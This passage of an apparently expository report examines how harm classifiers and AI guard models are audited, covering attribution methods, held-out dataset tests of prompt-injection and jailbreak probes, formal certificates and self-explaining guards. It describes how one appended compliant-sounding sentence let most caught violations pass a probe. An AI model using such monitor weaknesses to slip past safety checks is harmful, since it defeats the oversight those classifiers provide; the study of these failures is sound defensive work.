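Gomez and colleagues exaggerate the effect when they compare such a system to a judge who flips a coin in a third of all cases. By their own calculation, a typical disputed post splits the models about 14% to 86%, or roughly 5 against 30, while coin flips would split them evenly. The posts were also difficult. The reference model was 83% accurate on the dataset it had learned from but only 58% to 68% accurate on the other three. Still, even on the familiar dataset, the models disagreed on 28.6% of test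 posts.

The models disagreed on about 35% of posts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% of posts attacking women or men. They disagreed more often where human annotators had also disagreed, but they also disagreed on some posts where the annotators were unanimous, so ambiguous content explains only part of the disagreement.

An auditor cannot tell by querying a single deployed model whether its verdict on a post depended on the training seed. The auditor would have to ask the developer to train several versions and compare them. Rule lists have the same problem, since a Rashomon set can contain equally accurate lists that disagree. But someone who compares two lists can see which condition causes the disagreement and argue about which list is better.

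### Behaviour that nobody queries

Every outside test depends on someone's choice of inputs. HateCheck contained no dialects, so it could not reveal problems with them. UNMASK's search recovered six of the eight identities labelled in its comment data but missed "male" and "female". Random sampling avoids such gaps in principle, but it can easily miss rare failures. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 1,000 random comments, its true error rate could be as high as 0.3%. For Perspective, which handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, that rate would mean 1.5 million mistakes a day.

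Sadhu and colleagues' probe had a weakness that a tester could easily have missed. Putting a sentence with the opposite verdict before a case hardly changed the score, and neither did rewording the case. But when they added a single sentence in the style of a compliant company at the end, 72.4% of the violations that the probe had caught passed as compliant. The probe uses only the activations at the last token, so the end of the text has far more influence than the beginning. An auditor who knew this would test the end first, while one with only query access would have to think of trying it. The same added sentence reversed 3.4% of the word-count model's verdicts. In that model, an extra sentence affects the score only through the words it adds, so an auditor with the list of weights could have predicted the effect without sending a query.

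## Inspecting opaque classifiers from inside

An auditor who has a classifier's weights can record every activation and compute gradients. A gradient measures how quickly the score changes as a number inside the network changes. Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need this kind of access because auditors cannot learn enough from queries alone.

Queries test a system only as a whole. If a chatbot refuses a question about knives, a guard model may have blocked the prompt, the chatbot may have declined on its own, or an output filter may have withheld the reply. The user sees the same refusal in each case, so an auditor cannot work out the guard's error rate from refusals. An auditor could test the guard separately with access to its own responses, which Charnock and colleagues count as a form of grey-box access, and would not need its weights.

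Gradients make mistakes easier to find. An auditor who can only query the classifier has to guess which wordings of a threat it will miss, whereas a gradient shows which changes would lower the score fastest. This works less well on text than on images, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. Casper and colleagues report that it still finds failures on inputs people would be unlikely to try, such as strings that look like gibberish.

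Querying a model can also prove that a fault exists, but not that it is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who worries that a language model tells conservative and liberal users what each wants to hear. However many unbiased answers the auditor collects, the next one may be biased. If no classifier can predict a user's politics from the model's activations, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers this way, since it can hardly respond to information it does not hold. An auditor could check in the same way whether a toxicity model's activations reveal the dialect of a comment. If they do, the auditor has learned less, because the model may not use that information to classify the comment.

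Cen and Alur point out that queries have an advantage because their results show how the system would behave in practice, whereas someone has to interpret a finding about activations. Casper and colleagues draw mostly on research about chatbots and image models, and they report no test of their own on a harm classifier.

One proposal for protecting trade secrets is to have auditors run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work at the developer's offices under a confidentiality agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access to model internals as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. Goyal and colleagues give the example of the investigation into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

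### Assigning credit to words

To explain a single verdict, auditors often use common feature attribution methods such as SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients. SHAP and LIME need only the scores of altered texts, while integrated gradients needs the network's gradients.

The invented football comment shows how they differ. The neural network gave it a probability of 97%, which corresponds to a score of 3.5. Suppose an auditor removes the injury phrase ("legs broken"), the whereabouts phrase ("know where he parks") or both, and gets these results:

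| Phrases left in the comment | Score | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3.5 | 97% |
| Injury only | −0.5 | 38% |
| Whereabouts only | −1.5 | 18% |
| Neither | −2.5 | 8% |

SHAP uses a rule from game theory. It adds the phrases one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each phrase with its average effect on the score. If the injury phrase comes first, it raises the score from −2.5 to −0.5, a gain of 2. If it comes second, it raises the score from −1.5 to 3.5, a gain of 5. Its credit is the average, 3.5. The whereabouts phrase gains 1 or 4, so its credit is 2.5. The two credits add up to the full rise of 6. A 20-word comment has more than a million combinations of words, so practical programs test only a sample. *Explaining Hate Speech Classification with Model-Agnostic Methods* (Nandini and Schmid, 2023) notes that the version of SHAP that works with any model is slow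 even so.

LIME fits a small weighted sum that imitates the network near one comment. It creates altered versions by removing words at random, obtains the network's score for each, and gives more weight to versions close to the original. Nandini and Schmid write the explanation of a comment *x* as

ξ(x) = argmin over g of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g),

where f is the network, g a candidate imitation, L the mismatch between them, π_x the closeness to the comment and Ω(g) the complexity of the imitation. Suppose closeness halves with each phrase removed, so that the four versions in the table count 1, ½, ½ and ¼. The best-fitting sum then gives 4 to the injury phrase and 3 to the whereabouts phrase. Its score is off by a third of a point for the original comment and by 1.3 points for the version with neither phrase, which counts least.

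Integrated gradients starts from an empty baseline and turns all the words up together, adding up each word's gradient along the way:

credit of i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt,

where x is the input, x′ the baseline and t runs from 0 to 1. Let *a* and *b* be the strengths of the injury and whereabouts phrases, and suppose the network's score is −2.5 + 2*a* + *b* + 3*a*²*b*. With strengths of 0 and 1, this formula reproduces the table. When both strengths equal t, the slope is 2 + 6t² for the injury phrase and 1 + 3t² for the whereabouts phrase. Averaged over the path, these give credits of 4 and 2. In a real network, each word is a long list of numbers and a program approximates the integral. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, start from a list of zeros and take 500 steps.

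| Method | Injury phrase | Whereabouts phrase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| LIME | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Fall in score when the phrase alone is removed | 5 | 4 | 9 |

All of these numbers are calculated correctly. They differ because the methods measure different things, and because much of the two phrases' effect comes from their combination, so there is no single natural way to divide the credit. If the last term of the formula were 3*ab* instead of 3*a*²*b*, all four scores would stay the same, but integrated gradients would agree with SHAP. The difference comes from inputs in which a phrase is half present, which never happens in a real comment. An auditor who wants to know what would have reversed the verdict should use the last row, which is consistent with the impossibility theorems on attribution.

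An attribution can also cover only the input the model receives. Nandini and Schmid applied LIME to a network that classified tweets as hateful, offensive or neither with 82.6% accuracy. They had removed common words and pronouns before training, so no explanation could show whether "you" or "they" made a tweet look like an attack.

### Testing attributions by deletion

A deletion test checks whether the words with the most credit affect the score. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) defines its two parts by the change in the model's confidence. Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing the top-ranked words, and a large drop suggests that the explanation found words the model uses. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those words, and a small drop is better. In the football comment, all three methods rank the injury phrase first. Removing it lowers the probability from 97% to 18%,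 so comprehensiveness is 79 points. Keeping it without the whereabouts phrase gives 38%, so sufficiency is 59 points, which shows that the injury phrase alone does not explain the verdict. The test cannot distinguish between the methods in this case because it depends on how they rank the phrases, not on how much credit they give each one.

Researchers usually average over several cut-offs, such as the top 10% to 50% of tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) instead counts how often the verdict changes, and defines sufficiency so that a high score is good. Anyone comparing sufficiency scores from two papers therefore has to check whether a high or low score is better in each.

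Studies that include hate-speech models differ on which explanation method is best. *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024) found that removing the words chosen by LIME consistently changed the class probabilities more than removing those chosen by integrated gradients. *ferret* (2022) presents a program for comparing explanation methods and demonstrates it on a sentiment model and a hate-speech model. In one case it reports, SHAP did best and LIME failed every faithfulness measure. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) found that the faithfulness of gradient-based methods was more stable across languages. On posts mixing Hindi and English, LIME's choices overlapped most with the words people had marked, but it often missed parts of compound slurs because it works with whole words, while gradient-based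 methods can mark fragments. The gradient-based methods produced rankings that resembled one another and differed from LIME's.

These results give an auditor no reason to trust one method on every model. The test may also favor LIME and SHAP, since both build their explanations from altered texts, while integrated gradients doesn't use comments with words removed.

Deletion also creates strange inputs. Without "broken", the football comment begins "That referee needs his legs." If the score falls, the cause may be the odd sentence as well as the missing threat. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a softer test that blanks out part of each word's internal representation, in proportion to the word's credit. Other researchers substitute a neutral word. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results depend on this choice, so comparisons are fair only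 if every method is tested with the same kind of deletion.

Word-by-word deletion tests can miss redundant evidence. If a comment contains two slurs and either would be enough for a harmful verdict, deleting only one doesn't change the verdict, so the test suggests that neither matters. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) makes the related point that adding up importance scores suits toxicity poorly when several reasons matter independently but are redundant together.

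Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) give each word two scores in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*. Necessity measures how much the classifier's verdict depends on keeping the word, and sufficiency measures how reliably the word produces that verdict in other contexts. If a comment contains two slurs and either would get it flagged, each slur has high sufficiency and low necessity. If a comment is flagged only because two phrases appear together, both phrases have high necessity and low sufficiency. They used the scores to distinguish kinds of false alarm involving identity terms. If "Muslim" has high sufficiency, the classifier tends to flag any text that mentions Muslims. If it has high necessity but low sufficiency, the false alarm depends on the word in combination with something else in the sentence.

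Even a correct list of important words may reveal little about how the network represented them. Yu and colleagues point out that "trump" can be a verb, a surname or part of a building's name. Their method groups the network's internal representations of words in context, then explains a prediction by the group that contains its most important word. When they altered the representation linked to that group, in tests on several tasks including toxicity, up to 46% of predictions changed. This is some evidence that the network uses these groups, although most predictions stayed the same even in the best setting.

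All of these tests assume that the model's owner is honest, but Casper and colleagues note that an owner can make post-hoc explanations of a harmful decision misleading.

### Holding out a whole dataset

Attribution explains one verdict at a time. An auditor with access to activations can also check whether a classifier has learned to recognise harm or only the datasets its training examples came from. Fomin (2026) studied this in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using classifiers that detect malicious prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent processes, such as emails).

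Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets and recorded a language model's activations at the end of each user message. The classifier was a linear probe on these activations. In the usual test, part of every dataset goes into training and the rest into testing. Like Sadhu and colleagues, Fomin also left out one whole dataset at a time and tested the probe on it. (He merged a small dataset into a much larger one built on the same password game, which made 17 rounds.)

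| Language model | AUROC, usual test | AUROC, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the probability of ranking a benign prompt above a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Fomin could compare accuracy directly on the six datasets that had official test sets, though the samples differed somewhat. False alarms on ordinary business emails from Enron rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the training data included no Enron emails. Detection of attempts to extract a password fell from 99.5% to 79.4%. Accuracy on another dataset fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

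A classifier can do well on the usual test by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, because six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. For example, it can label an Enron email benign from its layout, without using its content. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify each prompt's dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. One-sided datasets don't fully explain the fall in accuracy, which was still 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt in reasonable numbers.

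Holding out a dataset can also remove the classifier's only training examples of a type of attack. When two datasets of direct harmful requests were held out one at a time, the probe classified 71.1% of their prompts correctly. When both were held out together, it classified 44.6% correctly. Some of the fall in the table is therefore probably due to missing examples rather than reliance on superficial patterns. Whatever the cause, the lower figure is more useful to a platform facing a new type of attack. However, it measures performance on existing datasets, not against attackers who adapt to the classifier.

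The failures also vary by model in ways an auditor could not have predicted. On one dataset of injections placed in tool results, the probe caught 98.9% of attacks on Llama's activations and none on the smaller Qwen model's activations.

Goyal and colleagues found a similar limit in lie detection, where more access sometimes made detectors worse. For one type of lie absent from the training data, their detectors did best with a summary of the reply's token probabilities. Adding activations from hidden layers lowered performance modestly, and with the most training data two detectors fell to about chance. Activations contain many details that happen to match the labels in one dataset, and a detector given more activations has more of these details to learn from.

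### Comparing a feature's weight with and without a dataset

To look for the shortcuts themselves, Fomin re-expressed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, the tool behind the features in LLMSymGuard, and trained a weighted sum on its features. He then retrained it with each dataset removed and compared the weights. For feature j, retention is

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j,

where w_j is the weight after training on everything and w_j^(−i) the weight after training without dataset i. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the data, 1.9 without one dataset, 2.1 without another and 0.06 without a third. The lowest ratio is 0.03, so the feature owes nearly all of its weight to the third dataset. Fomin counts a feature as a dataset shortcut if its retention is below 0.5.

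By this measure, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 for Gemma (44%). The share depends heavily on the cut-off, and for Llama it rises from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so an auditor who looked only at how often features were active in each class would have mistaken these six for useful signs of an attack.

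Low retention does not prove that a feature is superficial. Six of the 14 shortcuts came from the password game, the only source of password-extraction attacks in the collection. A feature that accurately recognised requests for a secret password would also lose its weight when the game's examples were removed. To distinguish it from a feature that recognises the game's standard instructions, an auditor needs a test like the edits in UNMASK, which change the suspected pattern and leave the attack intact.

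Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the fall in performance. Removing all 14 lowered average AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features carry the same information. None of seven remedies closed the gap. In one, he removed from the activations the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset of email attacks, but fell by 34 points on the injections in tool results and by 1.75 points overall. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack.

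### Reading a verdict from named features

With a weighted sum over features, the contribution of each feature is its weight times its activation, so the division of credit is exact. Fomin gives the example of a prompt that wraps a question about explosives in a role-play. The classifier rates it malicious with a probability of 89.6%, and these are five of its ten largest contributions:

| Name given to the feature | Weight | Activation | Contribution |
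|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic role-play | 9.84 | 1.62 | 15.89 |
| Harmful AI responses | 17.55 | 0.77 | 13.44 |
| Non-English text or encoding | 1.77 | 6.09 | 10.79 |
| Chemicals and explosives | 3.22 | 0.98 | 3.16 |
| Garbled characters | 1.92 | 1.18 | 2.27 |

Several names fit the prompt, and Fomin takes them as signs that the classifier recognised the attack. But four of the top ten names do not fit. The third and fifth don't match a prompt in plain English, and the other two are about multilingual text and minors. Either these names are wrong or the classifier added weight for something unrelated to the request.

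The list also omits most of the calculation. A probability of 89.6% corresponds to a total score of about 2.2, but the ten contributions add up to almost 60, so the remaining features and the constant must contribute about −57. A reader who sees only the top ten would think the evidence for the verdict was overwhelming and would miss everything that counted against it.

Fomin proposes multiplying each contribution by the feature's retention, which ranks dataset shortcuts lower. On 1,000 prompts, this changed the top 20 features in 98% of cases. The new ranking may better show features that generalise, but it is a less faithful account of the verdict. If a shortcut made the classifier flag an email, the auditor needs to see that shortcut at the top.

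Feature attribution can also miss the effect of deleted text. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to sparse-autoencoder features and changed the sentiment of texts in known ways. The attributions identified the features behind inserted sentiment fairly well (AUROC 0.79) but were near chance when words had been deleted (0.52 and 0.51). A deletion seems to change many features, each too slightly to stand out. In moderation, a missing phrase such as "he was joking" could matter as much as one that is present.

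Using sparse-autoencoder features instead of the original activations reduces performance for some models. With whole datasets held out, AUROC for Llama was 0.838 with the features and 0.912 with the activations. For Gemma, the features did better, with an accuracy of 76.2% compared with 68.3% for the activations.

### What a formal certificate proves

Attributions and held-out data describe cases that someone has tried, while formal verification aims to prove something about every case in a defined region. Nobody knows how to define a region of text that contains all harmful comments and no others, so Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, define a region in activation space instead. They trained three toxicity guards and ran 10,000 toxic texts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection, through each. They treated each text's activations just before the final step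 as the coordinates of a point, then rotated the axes so that a box drawn around the points would fit more tightly.

Each guard ends with a weighted sum followed by the logistic function. Within a box, this sum is lowest at the corner where each coordinate with a positive weight has its smallest allowed value and each coordinate with a negative weight has its largest. If the guard flags that corner, it flags every point in the box.

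For example, suppose there are two activations with weights of 2 and −1. The toxic texts have values from 1 to 3 on the first activation and from 0.5 to 1 on the second. The worst corner scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, a probability of 73%, so the whole box passes at a threshold of 50%. Adding a toxic text with values of 0.4 and 0.5 extends the box to 0.4 on the first activation. The guard flags this text, with a probability of 57%, but the worst corner now scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, or 45%. The certificate fails because of a point that combines the first activation of one text with the second activation of another, and perhaps no comment produces that point.

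In the experiment, every configuration of boxes failed for all three guards, including sets of smaller boxes around clusters of similar points. Odd corners can't fully explain this, because some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.07, far below the thresholds. A box that contains a text the guard misses can never pass, so running the guard on the 10,000 texts would have exposed these failures without a proof. The proof would add more if a guard flagged every known example and the question was whether it missed anything between them.

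Kezins and colleagues also modelled the toxic points as a Gaussian mixture, which is one or more bell-shaped clouds. The weighted sum turns each cloud into a normal distribution of scores, from which they calculated the share above the threshold. If a cloud's scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the guard would flag 98% of the cloud at a threshold of 50% and 73% at a threshold of 80%. The table gives their results for the usual threshold and for a cautious one, set so that the guard misses none of 100 toxic test texts. The number of false alarms on 100 benign texts follows from the published precision and recall.

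| Guard | AUROC | Cloud flagged, usual threshold | False alarms per 100 | Cloud flagged, cautious threshold | False alarms per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.956 | 55% | 6 | 100% | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.823 | 90% | 25 | 98% | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 80% | 3 | 80% | 3 |

GPT-2 is the worst of the three at separating toxic from benign texts but has the best figure at the usual threshold. The certificate measures only missed harm, as do benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that flags more texts, toxic or benign, scores well.

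A proof about the region may also leave out most harmful texts. Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 toxic texts and checked how many of another 100 fell inside. For the Llama guard, a single box contained only 23% of them, and smaller boxes raised this to at most 28%. Even if the single box had passed, the proof would have missed most new toxic texts from the same collection. A Gaussian mixture contained up to 97% of the 100 texts, but it gives a probability under an assumed distribution instead of a guarantee for every point.

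The region does not cover types of harm missing from the sample, such as self-harm or privacy violations. Verification also starts at the last layer, so it proves what happens to a point in the region but does not test the rest of the network, which determines where a new wording is placed. When a certificate fails, the method cannot turn the offending point back into text, so a developer learns that a gap exists but has no comment to study.

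### The same questions for a readable model

The rule list and weighted sum from the football example answer some of these questions without a separate method.

| Question | Opaque classifier with full access | Rule list or short weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Which words led to the verdict? | An estimate that depends on the attribution method | The rule that applied, or the weights |
| Does the model rely on quirks of one dataset? | Retraining without each dataset, then naming and testing features | Reading the conditions, then checking suspicious ones against the data |
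| What is it certain to flag? | Points in a region of activations | Texts that contain particular words |

Readable models also learn shortcuts. In one of Fomin's datasets, every attack is laid out as an email with the labels "Subject" and "Body". A weighted sum over words could easily learn to treat "Body" as a sign of an attack, and its accuracy would fall on other data, as the probe's did. Someone reading a short list of weights would notice the word at once and could delete it. This advantage shrinks with thousands of word weights, because other words can carry the same information, as the other features did when Fomin removed the 14 shortcuts.

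Guarantees show the difference most clearly. Rule 1 flags every comment that contains an injury word and a phrase about someone's whereabouts, however long the comment is and whatever else it says. The weighted sum gives 2 points each for "broken" and "know where", 1 for "legs" and −1 for "referee", and flags a comment that scores more than 3. An auditor can use the same worst-case reasoning as Kezins and colleagues to check whether it flags every comment with both "broken" and "know where". The lowest possible total, with "referee" present and "legs" absent, is exactly 3, so the model does not flag the comment. This time a person can read the counterexample: "That referee needs his nose broken. We all know where he parks." A developer could fix the gap by lowering the cut-off or removing the penalty for "referee", then recalculate the worst case by hand. The guarantee would still cover only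 comments that contain those words, and a threat in other terms would need its own rule or weight.

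## Explanations: whether they are accurate and whether they help people

Some developers build explanations into their guard models, so auditors do not have to apply an attribution method afterwards. Four guards from 2026 do this at different points relative to the verdict. *YuFeng-XGuard* describes a model that outputs a harm category and can then write its reasons. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LEG, which marks suspicious words while it classifies a prompt. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, which writes an argument for each possible verdict before choosing one. *RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that reasons in activations instead of words, and a second model that writes the explanation.

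| Guard model | Explanation | When it appears | F1 on WildGuardMix test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | A paragraph of reasons | After the verdict, on request | 86.6 |
| LEG (304 million weights) | Marked words | Together with the verdict | 87.7 |
| ARBITER 8B | Two arguments and a comparison, then evidence phrases | Arguments before the verdict, phrases after it | 89.1 |
| RealGuard 8B | A short text from a second model | After the verdict, on request | 88.3 |

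The scores come from separate papers but seem comparable, because an older guard, GuardReasoner 8B, has an F1 of 89.0 in two of the papers and 89.1 in a third. Accuracy is therefore little reason to choose one type of explanation over another, at least on familiar data. The LEG and ARBITER versions in the table were trained on WildGuardMix's training prompts. When they were trained on another dataset, AEGIS2.0, their scores on WildGuardMix fell to 79.0 and 84.2.

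Averages over many benchmarks depend more on who ran the test. YuFeng-XGuard's developers report a mean F1 of 82.8 on prompts and 85.7 on responses. Liu and colleagues used a different mix of benchmarks and measured 80.2 on prompts and 79.1 on responses for YuFeng-XGuard, compared with 82.8 and 81.6 for their own guard.

### Reasons written after the verdict

YuFeng-XGuard's first output token is a short code for "safe" or for one of 28 categories of harm. An operator can stop there or let the model go on to explain its verdict. In Liu and colleagues' test, the verdict took 34 milliseconds and the explanation another 1,159, so most operators would probably request explanations only for appeals and audits.

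As with the evidence in *SentGuard*, reasons written this late cannot have influenced the verdict, although training might still connect the two. For each example, the developers trained the model to maximise

log P(category | text) + log P(reasons | text, category).

They argue that this steers the model towards verdicts it can justify. But the second term rewards any reasons that fit the category, even if they aren't why the model chose it. For example, a guard that had learned to flag emails containing the label "Body" would probably still describe the attack when it flagged a real one, because its training explanations described attacks. The explanation would describe the email correctly but be wrong about why the guard flagged it.

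An experiment in *YuFeng-XGuard* suggests that the model's written reasons are not simply a record of how it reaches its verdict. The model usually gives its verdict first. When it wrote its reasons first instead, F1 was lower in all eight groups of tests, falling from 80.6 to 78.3 on ordinary responses, so the order must change some verdicts. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels made the reasons more useful, and writing them first then gave the better score in six of the eight groups. The developers left this step out of the released model because it did little for the faster, verdict-first order.

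In one of their examples, an online shop has banned several kinds of goods, including hunting tools, and someone asks for selling points for a mousetrap that also catches weasels. The guard flags the request with a confidence of 0.67. Its explanation discusses wildlife law and licensing, and concludes that the ban covers the product. A reader can't tell from it which other categories received the remaining third of the probability, or what counted in their favour.

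The paper's main experiments measure the verdicts and do not test whether the explanations are faithful. An auditor with the weights could test this by replacing the model's first token with the code for a different category and letting it continue. If the model wrote equally convincing reasons for the wrong category, a convincing explanation would not be evidence that the original verdict was right.

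### An explanation from a second model

A language model that reasons in words turns its activations into a token, then uses that token as input for the next step. RealGuard skips the token and uses the activations themselves as the next input. It takes up to six steps and stops early if the probability of an end marker exceeds 70%. The 8B version takes 1.6 steps on average.

Liu and colleagues started from GuardReasoner, which writes about 270 tokens of reasons before each verdict, and gradually replaced this text with hidden steps. This cut the time per verdict from 792 milliseconds to 57, and the average F1 for detecting harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals rose from 84.0 to 84.9. In a separate comparison, a version trained to give labels without reasoning scored 83.0, against 85.0 for RealGuard, the version with hidden steps. The hidden steps therefore probably help the guard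 reach its verdict, but nobody can read them.

A smaller language model, the audit decoder, writes the explanation. It receives the text, the guard's hidden states and a signal for which of the three questions to address, and it takes another 245 milliseconds to answer all three. The decoder learned from shortened versions of the reasons in GuardReasoner's training data. According to Islam and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote those reasons. The decoder's training therefore rewards it for writing what GPT-4o would have written about a text, even if RealGuard relied on something else.

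Liu and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each explanation was acceptable, meaning broadly consistent with the text and specific enough to support a judgement. They also used it to predict the correct label from the explanation. They then removed parts of the decoder's input.

| What the decoder receives | Explanations judged acceptable | F1 of labels worked out from them |
|---|---|---|
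| Text and hidden states | 87.7% | 83.9 |
| Text only | 83.8% | 82.3 |
| Hidden states only | 59.0% | 82.1 |

A decoder that receives only the text, with no information about what happened inside the guard for that case, still gives acceptable explanations 84% of the time. Passing this test therefore cannot show that an explanation describes the guard's reasoning. Adding the hidden states raises the rate by four points, which is some evidence that the decoder uses them. The hidden states also carry a good deal of information on their own, as the last row shows.

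Another problem with the label test is that it compares the label implied by the explanation with the correct label, not with RealGuard's verdict. The decoder does not receive the verdict, so if RealGuard wrongly flagged a harmless reply, the decoder could explain why the reply was harmless, and the test would count that explanation as a success. For an auditor, such an explanation would be worse than none, because it would hide the error it was supposed to account for.

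People also judged 386 of the explanations and agreed with the language model on whether they were acceptable 94.8% of the time. This supports using the model to judge acceptability, but the people applied the same criteria and, like the model, could not observe the guard's reasons. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a useful explanation need not be causally faithful. In one of their examples, a user asks whether "digoxen" is fatal and a chatbot answers that it is not, although an overdose of digoxin, a heart medicine, can kill. RealGuard labels the answer harmless, and the decoder adds that the answer provides factual information.

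A more direct test would be to keep the text the same, give the decoder the hidden states from a case with the opposite verdict, and check whether the explanation changes. If the explanation stayed the same, it would depend on the text alone.

### Reasons written before the verdict

Reasons that a classifier generates before its verdict can at least influence that verdict. ARBITER first writes the best case for calling a prompt safe, in up to 24 tokens, and then the best case for calling it unsafe. It compares the two in up to 40 tokens, picks the stronger one, and outputs a label with a list of evidence phrases. This takes 0.66 seconds per prompt, ten times as long as a version without reasoning.

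The training examples weaken the link between the comparison and the verdict. An untrained copy of the same language model wrote both arguments and the comparison without seeing the correct label. Islam and colleagues then added the correct winner and label to each example. When the comparison had favoured the wrong side, the model therefore learned from text that contradicted its label. Mistakes in the label also had a weight of 1.0 in training, compared with 0.1 for mistakes in the reasoning. An extra term in the loss pulls the model's internal representation of the comparison towards that of the correct argument. This should reduce the conflict, but the contradictory examples remain in the training data.

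To check the result, two annotators read the reasoning for 200 prompts, half of them unsafe. They found that the comparison agreed with ARBITER's final label in about 85% of cases. In the other 30 or so, it favoured the opposite verdict or was unclear. An auditor who read only the reasoning would get the guard's verdict wrong in many of those cases.

The annotators found that ARBITER's written comparison agreed with the correct label about 80% of the time, which is also lower than the accuracy expected of ARBITER itself. On the full test set, ARBITER wrongly flagged 13.5% of safe prompts and missed 14.0% of unsafe ones, so it should be right about 86% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of each. With only 200 cases, part of this gap could be chance. If the gap is real, ARBITER must be using information that its written comparison leaves out or gets wrong.

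Even perfect agreement would not prove that the reasons caused the verdict, because the model might favour one verdict from the start and write a comparison to match. An auditor could test this by replacing the comparison with one that favours the other side. If the label changed, the guard would be using the comparison; otherwise, the comparison would have little effect on the label.

Islam and colleagues' accuracy experiments do not establish how much the reasoning contributes. The table gives F1 scores for versions trained and tested on the same collection.

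| Version | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, ordinary loss | 83.9 | 88.0 | 81.3 |
| Both arguments, ordinary loss | 77.8 | 84.0 | 70.8 |
| One line of reasoning, weighted loss | 86.8 | 89.2 | 83.3 |
| Both arguments, weighted loss (ARBITER) | 87.1 | 88.9 | 82.2 |

With the ordinary loss, writing both arguments made the guard worse. Giving the label more weight in the loss removed that damage, and a single line of reasoning then did about as well as two opposing arguments. The experiment didn't test the weighted loss without reasoning, which might have done just as well. ARBITER's design has a clearer advantage on unfamiliar collections, where it gave the best result in 8 of 12 comparisons.

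### What removing the cited words can prove

An explanation that lists words is easier to test than one written as a paragraph, because an auditor can remove those words and run the guard again. LEG marks words with a small classifier that shares internal representations with the classifier that gives the verdict. The two run in parallel, and the verdict classifier does not take the marks as input.

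Islam and Surdeanu obtained the training marks from GPT-4o-mini. They asked it why a prompt was safe and, separately, why the same prompt was unsafe. If it gave the correct label both times, despite the false suggestion in one of the questions, they kept the words that appeared in both answers. For a request to hack into an account and steal personal data, these were "hack" and "steal personal data". The method produced marks for about two thirds of the prompts in AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix and 86% of those in ToxicChat. One human expert marked 50 prompts from each collection. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.44 and 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the disagreements were about where a phrase begins and ends.

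The words LEG marks match GPT-4o-mini's much better than the words SHAP or LIME mark. On AEGIS2.0, word-level F1 against GPT-4o-mini's marks is 79.6 for LEG, 45.9 for SHAP and 31.7 for LIME. However, LEG learned to imitate GPT-4o-mini, while SHAP and LIME try to find the words that moved a classifier's score. If the classifier relied on a bad clue, a correct explanation of its score would differ from GPT-4o-mini's marks.

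Islam and Surdeanu test faithfulness by masking the words that LEG marks with the most confidence. The table gives the classification F1 after masking for the largest version of LEG, trained and tested on the same collection.

| Words masked | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 88.0 | 79.8 |
| One | 66.1 | 83.9 | 70.9 |
| Two | 50.3 | 80.2 | 63.2 |
| Three | 37.8 | 77.7 | 56.8 |

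On AEGIS2.0, the verdicts clearly depend on something that masking removes. On WildGuardMix, LEG still has an F1 of 77.7 when its three top words are masked, which means it catches at least 64% of the unsafe prompts. The remaining words in those prompts are enough for a verdict of "unsafe", so the three top words alone are an incomplete explanation.

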